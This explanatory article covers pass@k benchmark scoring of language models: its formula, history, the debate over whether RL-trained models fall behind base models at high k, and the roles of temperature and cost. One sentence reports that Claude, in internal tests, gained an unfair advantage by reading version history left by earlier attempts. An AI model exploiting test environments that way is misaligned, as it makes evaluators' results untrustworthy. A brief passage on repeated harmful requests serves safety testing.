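# How the number of attempts per problem changes benchmark scores and their predictability

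## What it means to give a model k attempts

Pass@k scores an AI model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems whose answers can be checked. The model makes k attempts at each problem, and a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. The score is the share of problems solved, which some researchers call coverage. When k is 1, this is an ordinary test score, but the same model's score can be much higher when k is larger. Chen, Tworek and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python code, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

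The evaluator chooses k, so two laboratories can publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. The choice can also change which of two models scores higher, and how well the scores of small models predict the score of a large one. One short formula and the fact that some problems are far harder than others explain much of this.

### Why answers vary between runs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is why ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains. Each draw also changes the probabilities of later tokens, so two attempts at a mathematics problem can start with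 slightly different wording and end with different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, but the output can still vary between runs because computers round off numbers. The rounding can depend on the type of processor, how many processors share the work, and how many requests they handle together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a small rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

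In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One configuration, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0.

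### Attempts, verifiers and the probability p

An attempt is one independently sampled answer to one problem or, for an agent, one full run. A verifier is whatever decides if the attempt is correct. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected output. It can also be an answer key or, for formal mathematics, a proof checker. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a trial and a verifier a grader. In its example, an agent that books flights may end by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

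For a fixed model, problem and verifier, a single attempt succeeds with some probability p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p as fixed but generally unknown to the evaluator. Repeating the attempt can change the outcome but not p. Changing the model, prompt, temperature, tools or verifier can change p, so p measures the problem's difficulty for one setup. A problem meant to be easy can have a low p for one model and a high p for another.

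Chen and colleagues give three examples of p for the largest Codex model. It was 0.9 for writing a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.005 for one that unscrambles text that was scrambled in groups of three characters.

### The formula for one problem

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds in every other case, so for one problem

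pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table works this out for the three Codex problems and for a problem with p = 0.05.

| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

A model that has a p = 0.05 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. While k × p is small, pass@k is roughly k × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the score. As k grows further, pass@k rises more slowly. For a small p, it reaches about 63% when k equals 1/p, which is 20 attempts for p = 0.05 and 200 for p = 0.005. If p = 0, pass@k is zero for any k.

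In the k = 1 column, the problems with p = 0.9 and p = 0.05 have very different scores, but in the k = 100 column their scores are almost the same. As k grows, more of the score's remaining variation comes from problems that the model hardly ever solves.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which depends on how the evaluator ran the test. In the extreme case, all k attempts are copies of one answer, and pass@k equals p however large k is. Milder dependence occurs in real evaluations. Anthropic's guide describes attempts that fail together because the test machine is short of memory. If such a fault struck one evaluation in ten and ruined every attempt in it, the chance of solving a problem could not exceed 90%, even when the formula gives a higher figure.

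Dependence between attempts can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. An agent that learns from its previous failures may be useful, but its results no longer follow 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Another error is to apply the formula to things that are not attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat one submitted program's test cases as separate attempts, even though they are all checks on a single attempt.

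### Why the average comes last

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the per-problem values. The order of operations matters: apply the formula to each problem first, then average.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, with p = 0.9 and p = 0.01. After ten attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the first, and it has solved the second with probability 9.6%. The true pass@10 is the average of the two, 55%. Averaging p before applying the formula overestimates this because it treats both problems as medium difficulty. The mean p is 0.455, which gives 1 − 0.545^10, or 99.8%.

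For k above 1, averaging p across problems before applying the formula overstates pass@k unless every problem has the same p. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so problems with above-average p raise the score by less than problems with below-average p lower it.

The shortcut ignores that a failed attempt is evidence about which problem was drawn. Attempts are independent once the problem is fixed. But when someone draws one of the two problems at random, without knowing which, a first failure raises the chance that it is the hard one from 50% to 91% and makes the remaining nine attempts much less likely to succeed.

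On real benchmarks the gap is wide. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, in one of their setups. Putting that average into the formula gives a pass@5 of 88%, but the measured pass@5 was 52.9%. For Devstral-2, a stronger model with a pass@1 of 63.5%, the formula gives 99.4%, but the measured figure was 76.2%. Pass@1 alone is not enough to predict pass@5, because pass@5 depends on how p is spread across the problems, and two models with equal pass@1 can have quite different spreads.

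In practice, evaluators don't know p, so they must use a separate formula to estimate each problem's pass@k from a limited number of attempts.

### Multiple-choice accuracy and majority voting

Two other common scores look similar to pass@k and behave differently.

In the usual multiple-choice test of a language model, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this differs from measuring pass@k. Accuracy on one question is 0 or 1, while pass@k is a probability that can take any value from 0 to 1. Accuracy also depends on the wrong options, since a more tempting one can change the result. Finally, the multiple-choice procedure has no k, because it draws no samples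 from the model.

Majority voting also samples k answers, but the evaluator grades only the most common one. The correct answer therefore has to appear more often than any wrong answer, whereas pass@k requires it to appear only once. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.05 and that one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time. A hundred attempts will contain about five correct answers and thirty copies of that wrong one, so the vote will almost surely be wrong, while pass@100 is 99.4%. More attempts make the vote worse in this case, because the most common answer in a larger sample is more likely to be the one the model produces most often.

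Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. A user without such tests needs another way to choose. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of a hundred attempts was correct on 77.5%. When the researchers submitted only the one program of the hundred whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, they solved 44.5%. On many problems, the hundred samples included a correct program that this rule did not select.

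### Where the metric came from

Counting a problem as solved if any of a limited number of tries succeeds goes back at least to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019). Their system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. They measured the "success rate at B", the fraction of programs that the system got right within B trials. Each trial consisted of compiling one candidate program and running it on test cases. The system succeeded on 25.6% of programs when it used only the top-ranked translation of every line, and on 44.7% when it had 100 trials and a method for guessing which line had caused a compilation error.

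The system had up to 100 candidate translations for each line and tried combinations in order of estimated probability. Each failure changed what it tried next, so these trials were not independent samples. In one of the two test sets, 44.8% of the programs contained a line with no correct candidate, so the success rate could not have exceeded 55.2% even with an unlimited budget. With random sampling, by contrast, a model eventually solves any problem with p above zero.

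Chen and colleagues took up the metric in 2021, credited it to Kulal and colleagues, and applied it to independent random samples. Earlier tests of code generation had mostly compared a program's text with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that happen to look different. Running the program avoids that. Their benchmark, HumanEval, became one of three that recur in research on pass@k:

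- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python programming problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.
- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions.

All three are old and small by current standards. They still matter here because most of the published work on forecasting pass@k uses them.

### Scaling laws and the wish to forecast

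A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. These may be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text, or pretraining compute (the total arithmetic of training).

The Codex work contains a simple scaling law. Chen and colleagues measured the loss of models of different sizes on Python code kept out of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The loss was proportional to N^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the input tokens. Under this law, each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 0.74. A relation like this, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is called a power law. It forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extend the line to models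 that nobody has trained yet. Many scaling laws also add a constant, the irreducible error, for the part of the loss that more resources do not remove.

Developers want that extension. They pay for a large training run before they see its results, so a forecast from cheap models helps them decide whether the run is worth the money. A forecast of loss is only partly useful for this, because few people care about loss for its own sake and developers want to know how many problems the model will solve.

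OpenAI made a forecast of that kind for GPT-4. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it used smaller models to fit a power law to the negative logarithm of the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval. This quantity is 0 at a perfect score and grows as the pass rate falls towards zero. The fit successfully predicted GPT-4's result when extrapolated over a roughly thousandfold increase in compute.

This was one developer's forecast on selected problems, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that there was little other work to compare it with. A 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues had examined scaling on 46 tasks, but none required the model to generate an answer. When a model generates answers, evaluators must decide how many attempts to allow, a choice they don't face when measuring loss. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this number changes both the fitted law and how well it predicts.

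## Choosing k for the question being asked

The right k depends on how someone will use the model. A person who asks a chatbot one question reads one answer, so k = 1 describes what they get. A mathematician with a proof checker can check a thousand attempted proofs and keep one that works, so k could be a thousand for that use. The choice matters because scores often change a lot with k.

### How far scores move

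In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval and on APPS, a harder set of programming problems. Extra attempts produced a far larger relative gain on APPS. Codex solved 0.02% of the competition-level problems in APPS with one attempt per problem and 3.23% with a thousand.

Three years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) increased k further on five tasks in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent attempts per problem on four of them: samples of GSM8K and MATH, 130 mathematics problems written in the proof language Lean, and CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. On the fifth, a set of real GitHub software issues called SWE-bench Lite, each attempt was a full agent run, so they stopped at 250 per issue to save money.

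| Year | Model | Benchmark | k = 1 | Larger k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex-12B | HumanEval | 28.8% | 70.2% (k = 100) |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (k = 250) |
| 2024 | Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| 2024 | Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (k = 10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time scored 43%, so a much weaker model beat it when given 250 attempts. The Pythia result is the strangest of the four because the model has only 160 million parameters. Some of its successes may be lucky guesses, since MATH solutions are graded only on the final answer. On CodeContests, where a program has to pass a set of tests, all eight Pythia models scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect the models saw too little code in training.

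All of these models are obsolete. Extra attempts can do less to raise the scores of the strongest current models, at least on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% with one attempt. On the benchmark's version of pass@4, which groups the questions into families of four variants, all five scored 100%, so the larger k removes the differences between them.

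### When a larger k reverses a ranking

Suppose that model A has p = 0.9 on half of a benchmark's problems and p = 0 on the rest, while model B has p = 0.05 on every problem.

| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% |
| 13 | 50% | 49% |
| 14 | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |

A's score barely rises after the second attempt because it has already solved every problem it can. B keeps solving new problems and overtakes A at k = 14.

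In the Codex results, the ranking of two models changes with k. Tabnine, a commercial code-completion model, scored 2.6% with one attempt and 4.4% with ten, ahead of the smallest Codex model's 2.0% and 3.6%. With a hundred attempts, Tabnine scored 7.6% and the Codex model scored 8.6%. The last gap is fewer than two of HumanEval's 164 problems, so chance could easily explain it.

A different way of writing pass@k shows when such reversals can happen. *Beyond Pass@k* defines Cover@τ as the share of problems on which a model's p is at least τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Model A's Cover@τ is 50% for τ up to 0.9 and zero above that, while Model B's is 100% for τ up to 0.05 and zero above that.

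Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

To see why, consider one problem, which the model solves with probability p on each attempt. Its pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is zero at p = 0 and has slope k(1 − p)^(k−1), so integrating the slope from 0 to p recovers its pass@k. A problem contributes to this integral at threshold τ only if its p is at least τ, and Cover@τ is the fraction of problems that meet this condition. The benchmark's average pass@k is therefore the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ over τ from 0 to 1.

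The weights form a Beta(1, k) distribution, with mean 1/(k + 1). At k = 1 every threshold counts equally and the mean is 0.5. The mean falls to 0.09 at k = 10 and 0.01 at k = 100, so a high-k score mostly measures whether p is above zero rather than how far above.

This also explains why B overtakes A at k = 14 in the example. B's score equals the total weight on thresholds below 0.05. A's score is half of the weight on thresholds below 0.9, which is nearly 0.5. B moves ahead once more than half of the weight lies below 0.05, and at k = 14 that share reaches 51%.

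If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The models' ranking can therefore reverse as k changes only if their Cover@τ curves cross. *Beyond Pass@k* shows that the converse is false by comparing a model that has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. They tie at k = 1, and the first is ahead at every larger k. Comparing them only on pass@k would miss that the second model is perfectly consistent on the problems it can solve.

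### Do base models overtake their reinforcement-trained versions?

The best-known dispute about ranking reversals concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way of training models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR reliably raises pass@1 above that of the base model, which is the model before this training. Researchers disagree about what happens at high k, and about what it would mean if the trained model scored below the base model there.

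Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained with RLVR, using mathematics, code and image-based problems. The RLVR models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

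Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Besides comparing pass@k curves, they found that after training, more problems had success rates near 1, but more also had a rate of exactly 0. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model also solved almost every problem that the RLVR model solved. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

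One objection is that base models win at high k by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* gives the example of a test whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all of them. Guessing uniformly at random among the 30 values would give a pass@100 of 97%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to remove guesses by counting an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked that model's reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model beat its base model at every k they tested, up to 1,024. This fits their theoretical argument that rewarding only the final answer, as RLVR does, reinforces sound reasoning on average, because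 sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

But guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the correct attempts on the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one attempt with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model on 23 of 25. They found the same crossing in code generation, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests. However, the hand checks covered few problems, and Wen and colleagues' result depends on a judge that could be too strict with a base model's untidy but sound reasoning.

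In a later reply, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether the crossings were real. Yang pointed out that pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang therefore required statistical support for both a lead at some smaller k and a loss at some larger one, using error bands that hold for all k at once. Of nine public RLVR models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, one narrowly met this standard, but it no longer did after a correction for running many tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used, and all four visibly crossed their base models between k = 25 and k = 74.

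A test that fails to detect a crossing is weak evidence that none exists. In Yang's simulations for one of the nine models, a test on 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size he had estimated.

The token limit turned out to matter a great deal. An answer that runs out of tokens before it finishes counts as wrong, and base models tend to run out more often. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

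| Token limit | Base answers cut off | RLVR answers cut off | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visibly, but without statistical support |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes, with statistical support |

In this case the tight limit lowered the base model's scores and hid a real crossing. A tight limit can also favor the base model. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, two RLVR models lost more answers than their base model did and trailed it at every k up to 64, although both had led at k = 1 with an 8,000-token limit.

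Yang's cleanest test used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two RLVR models with 1.5 billion parameters led their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 percentage points at k = 1, first fell behind it somewhere between k = 11 and k = 63, and trailed by about 2 points at k = 128. The data did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. The models came from different training projects, so size may not explain the difference.

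The whole loss at high k came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. After RLVR training, the model kept repeating a single wrong answer on these problems, although the training helped with hard problems on average. Two AIME problems in this test show the pattern. The base model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts, while one trained model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Problems like the second hardly affect pass@1, but they matter a lot at k = 256. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, and that chance falls to 2.5% if training lowers p to 0.0001.

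*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also locates the damage in problems that the base model rarely solves, and attributes it to training on too few attempts. If p = 0.01 and training samples eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail. The update then has no correct answer to reinforce, and the model can come to favor a wrong answer before it produces a right one.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical version, modeling the training as a shift of probability among solution strategies shared by all problems. It proves that if each strategy works on some problems and fails on others, any update that raises pass@1 must lower p on at least one problem. If p falls on the hardest problems, the curves must cross.

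RLVR may still teach a model to solve new problems even when pass@k does not rise, because pass@k measures only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. Restricting the updates to problems on which all eight training attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 from giving the model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability and then applying reinforcement learning. The teacher adds outside knowledge, so this result is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

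*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, called the wider debate unresolved. The narrower question about rankings is more settled. Some RLVR models do fall behind their base models at high k. In further training runs that Yang controlled, all four models trained with a common RLVR algorithm dropped below their 1.5-billion-parameter base model near k = 200 and stayed below it up to k = 4,096. But the original claim that this happens in every case was too strong, and in Yang's cleanest comparison the loss was about two points. The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to the largest current systems.

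### One answer, one success or success every time

Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who will use the first answer they get. Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer using autocomplete, who wants a single suggestion.

A high k suits work in which one success is enough and somebody can recognise it, such as formal proofs or code with good tests. It also suits some safety testing. If an attacker can repeat the same harmful request many times, a safeguard that fails once in 200 tries will probably fail eventually, and a test at k = 1 would almost always miss that. In each case, k should be close to the number of attempts someone would actually make. Pass@10,000 is of very little use to someone who can make only ten attempts. If nobody can pick out the correct answer without an answer key, pass@k is only an upper limit on what a user could get.

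Other uses need the model to succeed every time. An agent that processes refunds is a liability if it gets one in ten wrong, even if its pass@10 is high. The all-k success rate, which some papers write as pass^k, measures how often all k attempts succeed. For one problem, it equals p^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The benchmark's score is the average over problems. It falls as k rises, whereas pass@k goes up. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, at least one success is almost certain, but the chance of ten successes is about 35%.

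Model A from the earlier example has an all-4 success rate of 33%, and model B's is below 0.001%. By the same reasoning that gave the threshold formula, the all-k success rate is an average of Cover@τ with weights kτ^(k−1). The weighted mean of τ is k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 at k = 4, so problems with a low p contribute almost nothing.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues compared recent models on pass@4, a lenient score, and on a strict score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The top five models all scored 100% on pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap was much wider for another model, which scored almost 99% on pass@4 and 18.6% on the strict score.

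Much of the drop for the top models occurs because small error rates compound over repeated tries. If each of four independent tries has a 97% chance of success, all four succeed 89% of the time. The strict score also doesn't distinguish between a model that gives different answers to the same question and one that handles one wording reliably but fails on another. Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the results apply to easy questions that models sometimes get wrong, not to easy questions in general.

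Cover@τ is useful when someone needs a specific level of reliability, because it gives the share of problems a model solves at least a given fraction of the time, such as 80%. The ranking of methods can depend on the threshold τ. *Beyond Pass@k* compared several reinforcement learning methods on a calculus task. GRPO, a widely used method, had the highest pass@1, at 59.7%, against 58.6% for a variant called KL-Cov. At τ = 0.8, however, KL-Cov had the higher Cover@τ, at 56.3% against 48.7% for GRPO.

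### Equal attempts or equal cost

Comparing two models at the same k treats their attempts as equally expensive, which they rarely are. Suppose an attempt by model B costs a twentieth as much as an attempt by model A. For the price of one attempt by A, which scores 45%, a user gets twenty by B, which score 64%. B is therefore ahead from the start at equal cost, even though at equal k it only catches up once both models have 14 attempts.

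Brown and colleagues made this comparison on SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for all three models and the prices of 2024:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The cheapest model solved the most issues, at less than a third of GPT-4o's cost. The comparison somewhat favors the cheapest model, because an issue counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed the tests, and a user would need such tests to know which attempt to keep.

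Prices change quickly, so Brown and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, by the amount of computation they used. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so one attempt by the larger model uses about as much computation as nine by the smaller one, if their answers are equally long. With a fixed amount of computation, the smaller model always solved more of the GSM8K, MATH and Lean problems, while the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

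The approximation pass@k ≈ k × p suggests why the answer depends on the task. When both models rarely succeed, nine attempts by the small model beat one by the large model only if the small model's p is more than a ninth of the large model's. On problems the small model can barely solve, its p is below that threshold.

A fixed k gives every problem the same number of attempts, including problems the model solved on the first try, which matters when one budget has to cover many problems. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose coverage@cost, the number of different problems a model solves for a given total number of attempts, tokens or dollars. This measure depends on both the model and how the user divides the attempts among problems.

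Meir and colleagues recommend making one attempt at every unsolved problem, dropping the ones that are solved, and repeating. They prove that, on average, no other way of dividing up the same number of independent attempts solves more problems. A failure is evidence that a problem is hard, so the next attempt is better used on a problem with fewer failures. They also give an example, with eight problems and 120 attempts, in which the model works on each problem until it is solved. The third problem is very hard and uses up all the remaining attempts, so the model never reaches the other five.

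### What evaluators report

Most published evaluations use k = 1, according to *Beyond Pass@k*, and those meant to probe the upper limit of a model's abilities often use 16 or 64. Researchers comparing training methods tend to report both a low and a high k, because a method can improve one score while lowering the other. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues at Meta (2026) use pass@1 to measure accuracy and pass@100 to measure diversity. "Diversity" is a loose label here, because pass@100 did not correlate in their experiments with entropy, the usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Pass@100 directly measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

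The k in a reported score can differ from the number of attempts the evaluator ran. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 reasoning models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions and ranked them by average accuracy. This is still a pass@1 ranking, and the extra attempts only make it more precise.

The precision matters because each competition had only 30 questions. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the four, rankings based on a single attempt per question had an average correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking, which means about 20 of the 190 pairs among the 20 models were in the wrong order. Ranking the models by pass@2, with all 80 attempts, gave a correlation of 0.94, or about six pairs in a different order. On this benchmark, using only one attempt per question changed the ranking more than raising k from 1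 to 2 did.

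## Sampling the attempts and checking the answers

Before counting successes, an evaluator has to decide how to sample the model's attempts and how a verifier will mark them. A setting that barely affects the score with one attempt can change it a lot with a thousand.

### Why the best temperature depends on k

To apply a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. Suppose one token has a 90% probability at T = 1 and the only alternative has 10%. At T = 0.8 the software picks the alternative 6% of the time, and at T = 0.2 about once in 59,000 draws.

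A low temperature therefore helps when the model's most likely answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this on four models with up to 20 billion parameters, usually drawing 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every problem, p either started at 1 at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell.

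For a whole benchmark, the best temperature tends to rise with k. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters did best at 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100, which they attributed to the greater diversity of samples at high temperature. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) points out that the best temperature for a single problem is the same at every k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k is highest wherever p is highest. The best temperature for a benchmark changes with k only because different problems have different best temperatures, so diversity alone can't explain the change.

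In one of Jeong's invented examples, half the problems are easy and get harder as the temperature rises, while the other half are hard and get easier:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| p on the easy half | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| p on the hard half | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| pass@1 | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| pass@10 | 97.2% | 99.0% |

With one attempt, the loss on the easy half outweighs the gain on the hard half. With ten attempts, the model solves nearly all the easy problems at either temperature, so the gain on the hard half determines which temperature scores higher.

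The best temperature can also fall as k rises. In another of Jeong's examples, a high temperature works well on four fifths of the problems and very badly on the rest. The best temperature is 1 for a single attempt but 0.72 at k = 3, because more attempts give more weight to the problems on which the high temperature does badly. The usual advice to raise the temperature for large k therefore rests on an empirical pattern, which an evaluator should check.

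### Comparing models at a fixed temperature

If an evaluator uses the same temperature for every k, some scores will be lower than the model could achieve. In tests by Orly and colleagues, every fixed temperature was about 10% worse at some k than the best possible mixture of temperatures. Choosing a separate temperature for each k recovered most of that loss.

The choice of temperature depends mainly on problems with p near 1/k, because the model solves much easier problems at any reasonable temperature and fails on much harder ones regardless. At k = 100, the problems that matter most have p between roughly 0.002 and 0.03. Orly and colleagues also found that the problems used for tuning don't need to match the test closely in difficulty. Even when they greatly distorted the mix of difficulties, this usually lowered the score by less than 10%.

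Tuning the temperature separately for each k makes it harder to study how scores change with k. In the Codex work, Tabnine's 2.6% for one attempt came from temperature 0.4 and its 7.6% for a hundred attempts from 0.8. Each problem's p changes with temperature, so 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't connect the two scores. A curve meant for extrapolation should use one temperature. A claim about the best a model can do at a given k should use a temperature tuned for that k, preferably on separate problems, because picking the highest of several noisy test scores inflates the result.

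A shared temperature can also suit one model better than another. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran Polaris-4B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, at the recommended temperature of 1.4, whereas their default for ordinary Qwen3 models was 0.6. Comparing base and reinforcement-trained models at a single temperature may therefore partly reflect which model that temperature suits.

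Wu and colleagues also argue for mixing temperatures. They sampled four Qwen3 models 1,024 times per problem at each of twelve temperatures. Pooling all the attempts raised the share of problems solved by 7.3 percentage points, on average over five benchmarks, compared with the 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6 alone. The pool contained about twelve times as many attempts, which could explain part of the gain. To check this, they gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts per problem at one temperature on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The extra attempts produced no new valid solutions, while mixing temperatures solved two more problems.

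That check covers one small model and one short test. Some problems may also seem to need a particular temperature only because of luck. Qwen3-4B solved one AIME problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the chance of success per attempt had been 2/1,024 at both temperatures, there would still have been a 14% chance that every attempt at 0.9 failed. The average success rate was almost the same at every temperature, so measuring pass@1 would not have shown these differences on rarely solved problems.

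Other sampling settings also affect scores. Chen and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. If a problem's solution needs a discarded token, p can fall to exactly zero, and no number of attempts will help. The limit on answer length can have an even larger effect. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that raising this limit could change pass@64 by more than 50 percentage points.

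### Picking the right answer

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out a correct answer whenever the model produces one. For mathematics problems without a proof checker, picking out a correct answer can be harder than producing one. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried three ways of choosing one: taking a majority vote, taking the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored highest, and weighting the vote by those scores.

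| | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Best selection method | 40.50% | 41.41% |

Majority voting and the reward model selected almost none of the extra correct answers. A majority vote can't select an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. But a better verifier might recognize more of the correct attempts by their reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 attempts with correct final answers on GSM8K, and more than 90% had sound reasoning.

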